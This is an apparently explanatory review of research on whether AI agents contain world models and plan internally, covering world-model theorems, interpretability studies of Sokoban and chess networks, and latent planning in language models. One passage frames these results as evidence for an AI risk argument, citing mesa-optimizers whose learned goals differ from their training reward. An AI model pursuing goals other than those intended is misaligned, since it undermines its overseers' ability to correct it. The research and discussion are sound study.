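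In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that machines could behave intelligently without an internal one. Richens and colleagues take their theorem to rule this out for general agents. They infer that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning how the world works. Where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, the agent will have to learn while acting, and only as fast as it can try things.

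### The test on a small world

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

With goals up to a depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Raising the depth to 600 reduced the most experienced agents' error only to 0.031, probably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. The procedure also worked better than the theorem guarantees. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no useful bound on the error, but the estimates were still fairly accurate because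 the agents did well on average.

However, these agents already had world models. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to choose its actions. The procedure had access only to these actions, so the experiment shows that it can recover an existing model. The theorem implies that a network trained without an explicit model would also have to develop one if it became competent enough, but the experiment doesn't test this.

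### Goals that end at the next step

The result doesn't hold for agents that care only about what happens immediately. A second theorem from Richens and colleagues shows that such an agent can be perfect while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Suppose running the fans gives a 90% chance that the grain will be drier at the next reading, and leaving them off gives 60%. Running them is the better choice, and still would be if the chances were 9% and 6%. The agent has to know which action is better, but not how likely either is to work.

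The proof uses an even simpler case, in which every action has the same effect. Every policy is then perfect for immediate goals whatever the probabilities are, so nobody can work out the probabilities from the policy. With a longer goal, the agent may have to compare uncertain routes, and knowing the best next step for each separate outcome is no longer enough. So the theorem gives a reason to expect world models in systems that manage projects, but not in every system that acts well.

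An agent needs to know still more if its surroundings change. In 2024 Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. Suppose two gauges in a grain store always rise together because one drives the other. While they stay connected, an agent can achieve its goals by knowing that they rise together. But if someone disconnects one, the agent needs to know which gauge was driving the other.

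### Agents that toss coins or can't see

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and can always see the state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent that acts at random has to meet a stricter standard, with δ below 0.5. The door example shows why. Exactly one of the two alternatives can come true on any run of ten attempts, and their best chances add up to 1, so a robot that tosses a coin to choose between them succeeds half the time. That is at least half the best possible chance, so the robot meets the standard for δ = 0.5 on these goals without knowing anything about the door. To meet the standard for a δ below 0.5, it has to favour the better alternative when the difference between their chances is large enough.

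The estimate is less accurate for these agents. For N attempts, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L ÷ N) + 2L ÷ 3N + 1 ÷ N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − 2δ))

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.4 and 25 attempts, this comes to 0.28. The bound for an agent that never acts at random is 0.13.

The theorem also holds for an agent that can't tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that this depends on how the theorem defines goals. They concern the real state of the world, so a robot can achieve one without knowing it has. They also have no time limit, so the robot can wander at random until it happens to reach the door and press the button. Its only real decision is the first move, and for that it needs to know the probabilities. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, and every room looked the same, a perfect robot wouldn't need to know them. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow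 success counted for less than fast success. The extension is correct, but it shows less about coping with a partly hidden world than its title suggests.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions are enough. You could ask the robot to choose between the door opening several times in a row and the door failing to open once. For the worn button, the chance of three openings in a row is 34%, of four is 24%, and of a single failure is 30%. A perfect robot therefore chooses three openings over the failure, but the failure over four openings. Those two choices put the probability that the button works between 0.68 and 0.72, and questions about longer runs make the estimate more precise.

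### From a world model to a planner

Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. The difference between containing a model and using one is larger than it may seem, because an agent can hold a world model in a form that doesn't look like one.

A robot that faces only the ten-attempt goals from the door example could store one number for each state, action and result. For the button, that number would be 7. The robot would move left if k is at least that number and right otherwise, then wander, pressing the button whenever it reached the door. No robot could do better at these goals. The stored numbers would be a rough world model, since dividing them by ten gives estimates of the probabilities. But the robot would never form a course of action or predict a result while it ran, so it would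 be closer to the grain-bin fan controller, with a longer list of rules.

A robot that could achieve every goal up to a large depth would need much more than this. The experiment's small world has 100 combinations of state and action, but by Cifuentes's count, the number of goals of depth 51 that offer just two alternatives has about 3,000 digits. No list of ready-made answers could cover them all. The obvious solution is to keep one world model and plan for each goal as it arrives, which is the best argument for getting from the theorem to planning. But neither paper proves that this is the only solution, and one formula can sometimes replace an enormous amount of looking ahead, as it does in Nim.

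For the location step, the theorem shows that any sufficiently general agent contains a world model, which is one of a planner's two main ingredients. The other is a process that uses the model to compare actions. Adding that process may not be hard, since Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to find a good policy for any well-defined objective. People could also use such a model without building an agent around it, which is the idea behind Bengio's Scientist AI.

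The theorem gives less support to the generality step. It assumes an agent that can achieve many long goals, so it can't show that a system that proves theorems or forecasts the monsoon has to be such an agent. It doesn't support the objectives step either, because the agent, like Google Maps, gets its goal from outside and can stop once it has achieved that goal.

A proof that high competence requires an agent to compare actions internally would have to rule out every other method, probably by limiting the agent's memory and computing time. Neither paper sets such limits. Without such a proof, researchers have to examine particular systems to find out whether they plan, as some have done with game-playing networks.

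## Game-playing networks that learned to look ahead

Two game-playing networks make good tests of the location step, because nobody built a planner into either of them. One solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and the other chooses moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines its network with a separate search program, but researchers have studied the network alone. Both networks play well enough to suggest that they work out later moves before choosing the next one, and researchers have examined their internal activity to check.

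### A puzzle with moves you can't take back

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small grid of walls and floor. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible. The general puzzle is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a shortcut for it like the one for Nim.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban by trial and error. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for getting a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. They gave it no model of what its moves would do and no procedure for trying them out in advance. The network is recurrent, meaning it keeps an internal state from one step to the next. It has three layers, or stages of calculation, and runs through them three times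 before each move.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of a set of levels it hadn't trained on. A network designed around a planning algorithm solved 56%. The first network had trained on levels with four boxes, but it did only 3.5% worse on levels with seven. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for a few steps at the start of each level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The board doesn't change while the network stands still, so the gain must come from the extra calculation.

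Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour. They asked whether a network that copied a planner's choices almost perfectly should be ruled out as a planner because of how it works inside. But behaviour alone can't settle the location step, because a large collection of learned rules might produce much the same moves.

### Reading a plan from the network's activity

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They set three conditions for saying that it plans:

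- It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
- It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

They used *linear probes* to look for plans. A linear probe multiplies each of a network's internal numbers by a weight, adds up the results and uses the totals to predict some fact. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on examples with known answers. Since the probe is too simple to compute much, accurate predictions suggest that the network had already computed the fact.

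The Sokoban network stores 32 numbers for each square of the board in each layer. One probe used them to predict whether the agent would push a box off that square later in the level and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side. Both were far more accurate than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly form connected paths from the boxes to the targets. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar probe that predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

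The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct. In one level, the arrows first traced an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. In another, the arrows switched a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra runs through its layers. Over those runs, the arrows predicted the agent's later moves steadily better. This is what you would expect from a network that revises its plans, but a few illustrated levels can't show how often it does so or how it compares routes.

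### Changing the plan

A probe can also pick up information that a network holds but never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the plans to see whether this affected what the agent did.

Bush and colleagues used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which it could push a box to its target by either kind of route. The agent normally took the short route. The probes had learned one pattern of numbers that stands for "never" and others that stand for each direction. The researchers added the "never" pattern to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and a direction pattern at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of a similar size.

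| Layer changed | Walking route, probe's patterns | Walking route, random patterns | Box route, probe's patterns | Box route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, so simply disturbing the network explains some of the successes. But the probes' patterns did much better, especially in the third layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the arrows moved to the long route after the change, which suggests that the network had formed a new plan and wasn't just making an odd move.

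The network's training history fits this explanation. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million. The copies benefited reliably from thinking time only once the probes could decode their plans well.

Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 paper helps to explain what the extra time does. In some levels, putting the first box on a target too early blocks the others. The agent tended to push that box about four steps too soon, and six steps of thinking time at the start prevented the mistake. The agent also gains time on its own by walking in a circle before it makes an irreversible move. Its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Taufeeque and colleagues then trained the network with an extra action, standing still, that was penalised less than walking. The agent made about as many circles as before but stood still for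 more of the steps in them, as you would expect if the circles served to gain time.

### Forwards from the boxes, backwards from the targets

Several paths of arrows grew at once, some from a box towards a target and others from a target back towards a box. Programmers call this bidirectional search, and it is often more efficient than searching from one end.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found much of the machinery in the network's weights, the fixed numbers that training had adjusted. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each of which is a grid of numbers laid over the board. Fifty-nine of them store parts of planned paths. In one channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. The network builds a plan roughly like this:

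1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent as the beginnings of paths.
2. On each run through the layers, it extends the paths a little further, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It tends to continue in a straight line and to turn only when something is in the way.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps. This leaves room for another route.
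4. Where two paths would take a box in different directions from the same square, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.
5. Other channels read the next action from the finished path.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by wiping what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because there were more path channels than others, they also wiped a random 37 of the path channels, and the loss was still 41.3%. They found the same kinds of machinery in four other networks trained from different random starting points. They also used what they had learned to improve the agent. After they made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

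AI agents have also partly replicated Bush's findings. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans. The agents had no internet access and weren't given Bush's results. On average they recovered 75.8% of the 11 findings Du and Chung had picked from Bush's paper, but missed the bidirectional search. This isn't fully independent evidence, since Chung worked on both papers and Bush's paper may have been in the models' training data.

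### Whether the Sokoban network compares its plans

A network that plans must also compare possible courses of action. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several complete plans, score each one and choose the best. They had looked for a number representing each plan's value and hadn't found one. The benefit of thinking time was also unrelated to how much work a standard search program had to do on the same level.

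A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gave a more favourable answer. The strength of a path behaves somewhat like a score, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the stronger of two conflicting paths survives. But path strength takes no account of length, even though the training reward penalised every step. Shorter routes usually win because their two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

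The network therefore forms possible routes, its weights encode where a push would take a box, and the routes compete. This is enough to call it planning, even if the choice comes more from competition between routes than from a separate evaluation of them. The Sokoban network supports the location step of the argument, because training rewarded only results and a planner still developed inside the network without anyone building it in.

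### Grandmaster chess without a search program

Chess programs traditionally plan by trying out enormous numbers of move sequences. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without this search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that does search, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict the estimates.

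A short program has the network rate each legal move, then plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also found the whole sequence of moves in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. It can't have memorised most of the answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

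This is a very limited kind of planning, because the program compares possible actions by their predicted results but considers only the next move. Anything the network takes into account about later moves has to be part of its prediction. Stockfish did the long search earlier, when it prepared the training data, much as evolution did the slow part for the squirrel that buries nuts. The paper's title calls this "amortized" planning, because the search is done in advance and its computation is spread over all the games the network later plays.

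The lack of search weakened the network's play. In a tournament between programs, the network was rated 2299, while Stockfish, with the same short time limit used to generate the training data, was rated 2711. With that advantage, a player would expect to score about 91%. The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between winning plans from one turn to the next, and sometimes it failed to win, because it evaluates each position separately and has no record of its earlier moves. To address this, the researchers used Stockfish to choose among the winning moves.

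Ruoss and colleagues' results suggest that a network can play chess very well without a search program at the time of play. The study didn't examine the network's activity, so it doesn't show whether the network looks ahead internally. Researchers have examined the activity of a different network, the one inside the chess program Leela.

### Finding a future move inside Leela

Leela's network learned from the results of tree searches by an earlier version, so planning went into its training data too. In the tournament Ruoss and colleagues ran, the network that chooses Leela's moves was rated 2292 on its own and 2858 with a modest amount of tree search added. Whatever the network does internally, it does not fully replace a search program.

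Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the tree search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version couldn't. In one, White moves a knight to the square g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The sacrifice looks bad unless the player foresees the rook move.

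The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could test the squares one at a time with *activation patching*. It works like this:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record its probability for the correct move.
2. Make a small change to the board that spoils the solution, such as removing a piece, and run the network on the altered board.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but replace the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
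4. See how far the probability of the correct move falls. A large fall means that the replaced numbers contained something the network needed.

In the middle layers, the square where the player's following move would land mattered an unusual amount. In the example this is h4, even though the network only has to choose the knight move. Patching that square in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct move by enough, on average, to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Even the most important of the remaining squares in each puzzle had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. (This comparison leaves out the square with the altered piece and the one where the immediate move lands, which matter for obvious reasons.)

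Jenner and colleagues also found how some of this information travels. An *attention head* is a part of the network that moves information between squares. One head often carries information from the landing square of the later move to that of the immediate move (from h4 to g6 in the example). They cut this link by setting one of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe also identified the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

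These results are strong evidence of look-ahead, because the network holds information about a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They are weaker evidence of planning, because Jenner and colleagues examined only the best line of play and didn't test whether the network compares it with others. They also chose difficult puzzles, so the network may rely on simpler heuristics in most ordinary positions.

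*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looked for moves further ahead and for signs that the network compares lines of play. Cruz found traces of the fifth move and only faint traces of the seventh, counting both players' moves. To test for comparison, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two good moves. Patching the landing square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, as you would expect if it weighed the two lines against each other.

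However, neither study found that the opponent's reply had much direct effect when it landed on a square of its own, although a chess planner should take replies into account. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to matter. The network's behaviour also varied a lot with the pattern of squares involved and with whether checkmate was near. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The evidence for planning is therefore stronger in the Sokoban network, where researchers have traced how a plan grows and how one route replaces another.

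### Correct moves that the network drops

Even if a network looks ahead, the result may not decide its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, connected each layer of Leela's network directly to its output to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. They often found the correct move in the middle layers and a different one in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 in a similar set of puzzles that the network solved.

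About 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and nearly half led to checkmate. In 68% of cases, the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. The network also has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97% of the puzzles, this output gave the player a better chance after the correct move than after the one the network chose.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects. The landing square of the later move still mattered, and probes identified that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 63% of the puzzles, the correct move still ranked first until the last stage of calculation. That is hard to explain if look-ahead had failed and an earlier layer had found the answer by chance.

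Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the answer. Through the late layers, the network gives increasing weight to protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats. They used ordinary chess positions to work out how to change the network's activity so that it gave less weight to those threats. When they made this change just before the final layers, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

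The 71.7% should be interpreted cautiously because winning moves in puzzles are unusually aggressive, so almost any change that makes a network play more aggressively should help it solve them. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than recover answers the network already had. Random changes of the same kind helped much less, which supports the suspicion about safe play.

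The training objective doesn't seem to be the cause. Leela's network is trained to match how often a tree search explores each move, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, it spent 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so training on such positions would have pushed the network towards the right answer. More likely, the network learned to favour cautious moves because they usually work in ordinary games, and it favours them even in positions where they don't. With its tree search switched on, Leela finds the correct moves if it searches enough, so the external planner can override the network's preference for cautious moves.

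A built-in planner can also influence an agent's behaviour less than it appears to. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested AI agents with explicit world models on simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Some agents scored well even though their models predicted poorly just a few steps ahead. When they made one of these agents rely on its model alone, its scores on two tasks fell sharply, so other learned parts must have been compensating for the model's errors.

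This counts both for and against the argument about risk. A planner found inside a network may not control what the network does, but a network that fails may still have the ability it seems to lack, since a fairly small change to its activity may bring that ability out.

### Objectives that end with the game

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their Sokoban agent as a *mesa-optimizer*, a 2019 term for a system that has learned to pursue goals by internal reasoning. They point out that the agent ignores the cost of each step when it values routes, although the training reward includes that cost. This is a small and harmless example of Levine's point that a trained system may not adopt its reward as its goal.

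It is weak evidence about the objectives step, however. The agent tries to get boxes onto targets, and the level ends once they are all there. Nothing in the game could reveal a longer-lasting aim, because the agent can only move up, down, left or right. It can't get a faster computer or stop anyone from switching it off. The closest it comes to gathering resources is walking in circles, which gains it time. But training could have produced that habit without any plan to gain time, because runs in which the agent paced tended to earn more reward.

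Both games are also unusually well suited to planning, because the player sees the whole board, the rules never change, and each move always has the effect the rules specify. A company manager planning next year's products has none of these advantages. Guez and colleagues left open whether their approach would work in environments as complex as the real world, and Bush and colleagues say nobody has shown that a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

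The choice of games also limits what these studies can show about general intelligence. Researchers use Sokoban and difficult chess puzzles because solving them seems to require thinking ahead, so it isn't very surprising to find look-ahead in networks that solve them. Neither network can do anything outside its own game, so studying them doesn't test the generality step.

They do make it harder to defend one reply to the argument, that a planner is too complicated to appear unless somebody designs it. The Sokoban network has only about 1.3 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards, yet ordinary training produced a planner in it. Developers who train much larger networks on long tasks where planning helps should expect some of them to learn to plan too.

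## Language models that choose a word before they reach it

Training rewarded the Sokoban network for finishing levels, which planning helps with. A base language model is trained only to predict the next word, so it might choose each word only when it reaches it. Rhyming poetry is a good test of whether it chooses words earlier, because a writer who ignores the rhyme until the last word of a line can easily get stuck.

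### A rhyme chosen at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model improvised, starting a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

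The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model's calculations from 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that often stand for something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. They then traced the features that led to "rabbit". Several important ones were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for words that rhyme with it, including "rabbit" and "habit".

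To check that these features affected what the model itself wrote, the researchers changed them. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed too, because the "rabbit" features had also been promoting "like", which leads into a comparison with an animal. When they suppressed both rhymes and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the model tended to end on "green". The same change had no effect at any position other than the line break. The researchers inserted words in a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the inserted word. After a first line about boxes of books, for example, it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green".

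This is strong evidence that the model can choose a word several words ahead, but not that it usually does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. Either their method missed the features in the others, or the model sometimes chooses the word only when it reaches it. They also say that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes.

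Anthropic later repeated the test on a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different method. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of the model to describe its internal activity in words and another to turn the description back into activity. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", turned both versions back into activity, and used the difference between them to alter the model's own activity. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", although "mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The edit worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

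### Why a readable future isn't a plan

*Latent planning* is planning that happens in a network's internal activity without appearing in its text. Many studies have looked for it by training probes to predict a model's future words from its current activity. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this isn't enough to show that a model is planning.

Suppose a model is writing the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe that reads the model's activity at 6 could probably predict that it will write 14 four steps later, because the present number determines all the later ones. But the model only has to add two at each step, so it never needs to compute 14 in advance.

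Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a word or idea that causes it to produce that word at least two places later, which they call *forward planning*. The same representation must also cause the model to write words that lead up to it, which they call *backward planning*. A model completing "The capital of Texas" might meet only the first condition. It may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would write "is", the word in between, whatever the capital was called.

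They also show that a successful probe can be misleading. They asked several models to continue children's stories with a sentence introducing a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal before the model began to write. The probes did fairly well on some models. The researchers then replaced the activity at that point with activity from a prompt that had produced a different animal. If the probes had found a plan, the second animal should have appeared, but it did so in less than 10% of cases for every model. The words leading up to the animal weren't specific to it either. For example, one story introduced "a small, curious fox", but the same adjectives would suit many other animals.

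### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's main test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "a" or "an", and the model can't choose correctly between them without some information about the noun that follows.

Training a model only to predict the next word still rewards it for working out which noun is coming. Suppose a model gives "accountant" a 70% chance of being that noun, "bookkeeper" 20% and "auditor" 10%. It should then give "an" an 80% chance, since "accountant" and "auditor" both take "an". A model that ignored the noun might instead use the overall frequency of "an", which was 23% in Hanna and Ameisen's examples. If the next word is "an", the first model's loss is 0.3 bits and the second's is 2.1 bits, so training would favour the first.

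The researchers tested five models from Qwen-3, an open family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The models have between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A second task used sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which the model must continue with "is" rather than "are" because one dog remains.

| Parameters | "An" when the noun needs it | "Is" when the answer is 1 |
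|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Rarely, if ever |
| 4 billion | Sometimes | Just under half the time |
| 8 billion | More often | Always |
| 14 billion | Over 80% of the time | Always |

The small models could do the subtraction, but they didn't use the answer in time to choose the verb that came before it. When the researchers supplied the verb, every model gave the right number, and the small ones did so even after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

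In the larger models, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that were active before the model had written the article ("a" or "an"). Setting such features to zero made the model less likely to choose "an" correctly. Where a model had failed, making them five times as strong greatly improved its chance of choosing "an", even in models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features didn't help. These changes had little effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because "a" is the usual choice and a model can get it right without planning.

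When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the "accountant" feature while holding all the others fixed, its effect on "an" was much weaker. Most of the effect must therefore pass through intermediate features, such as ones for "say *an*", rather than come from a direct learned association between the two words. The model's choice of "is" before "1 dog", which isn't a stock phrase, is also hard to explain by supposing that it treats phrases like "an accountant" as one long word.

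The results in other languages were mixed. The models did worse at choosing between the Spanish articles *el* and *la*, and had few planning features for that task. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". When the researchers replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another, the measure word changed to match in 20% of cases for the weakest model and 52% for the strongest. All these tasks require planning only a word or two past the next one.

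### Couplets that rhyme without much planning

The Qwen-3 models planned much less when writing rhymes, which require looking further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines to rhyme with. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if a matching vowel was enough, but when the researchers traced how it did so, they found that it mostly improvised. It began the second line with little representation of how the line would end. Near the end, features that mark the last few words of a line caused it to retrieve the sound it had to match from the end of the first line.

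They then tested both conditions by replacing the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line with those for a different sound. The 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, and had the model complete each while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. It was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme in both cases, so the earlier words of the altered line hadn't made that rhyme more likely.

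In a small minority of couplets, however, the 14-billion model had a feature for a particular word, such as "night", shortly before it wrote "in the night". Boosting features like this in children's stories sometimes made a model add a suitable lead-in, such as "had a recurring dream". But even with the largest model, only 10% of attempts produced the feature's word in a coherent sentence that had changed to fit it.

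In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found planning in much smaller models. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. To change a model's rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged its activity on first lines ending in each sound, subtracted the "-ing" average from the "-ight" average, and added the result to its activity at the end of a new first line. One model had followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

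To test whether the earlier words of the second line prepared for the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. The model now had no cue to rhyme, yet all 23 models still produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The change of rhyme also carried over to this test. In a separate experiment, the researchers could shift the choice between "a" and "an" by changing a planned answer.

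The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Maar and colleagues count any effect above chance as evidence of planning, and they agree that it is weaker in smaller models. Hanna and Ameisen ask whether a model plans well enough to get the right word. Representing the sound to match is also different from having chosen a word. Maar and colleagues usually altered the last word of the first line, and a model that responds may only be reacting as if the user had written a different line.

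### Where the rhyme is stored, and whether the model uses it

Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) separated these possibilities by comparing two places, the last word of the first line and the line break after it. Like Jenner and colleagues with the chess network, they used activation patching. In one test, they ran the model on a first line ending in "fear" and copied the activity at one of these places into a run on the same line ending in "fright". They then checked whether the model switched to a second line that rhymed with "fear", such as "and hoped that someone would appear".

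| Model | Switched rhyme after a change at the last word | Switched rhyme after a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in the larger models. But of the 14 models Ma and Rui tested, only the largest Gemma relied on that information. The others kept going back to the word "fright". So the first three models in the table held readable information about the coming rhyme at the line break but didn't use it, which is what Hanna and Ameisen warned about.

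About halfway through its layers, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma moved information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this to five attention heads. Changing the information those heads carried redirected 57% of the rhymes, compared with 63% when the researchers replaced everything at the line break in the most effective layer. These figures are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of first lines. Size alone can't explain why Gemma does this, because Llama is more than twice as large and does nothing similar. Maar and colleagues also found that changes at the line break worked well in an older Gemma with only 9 billion parameters. Nobody has yet explained what is different about Gemma.

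A model that keeps drawing on "fright" may still choose its words with the rhyme in mind, so Ma and Rui's result doesn't rule out planning in the other models, though it does make the carrot couplet look less typical. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's result on small open models and found that changes at the line break had no effect on the rhyme across 8,640 lines. It concludes that those models choose the rhyme when they reach it. It describes Anthropic's finding as "not recovered" rather than refuted, partly because Claude 3.5 Haiku is at least hundreds of times larger than the models it tested.

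### Sentences and paragraphs

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes asking a model for a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". When the requested length was ten words or fewer, the model almost always matched it exactly, and at 24 words its typical error was still under four words. The model has to look ahead somewhat, because the sentence must lead up to "telescope" at the right point, but it needn't compose the whole sentence in advance. It could keep count of the words left and start steering towards "telescope" when few remain.

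Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, looked for information about entire paragraphs in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They recorded the model's activity at the break before a new paragraph and tried to turn it into text in two ways. First, they copied the activity into a fresh run of the model, which had no other text to work from, and let it write. Second, they trained a simple translator to convert the activity into a numerical summary of the paragraph, which a separate program could expand into words.

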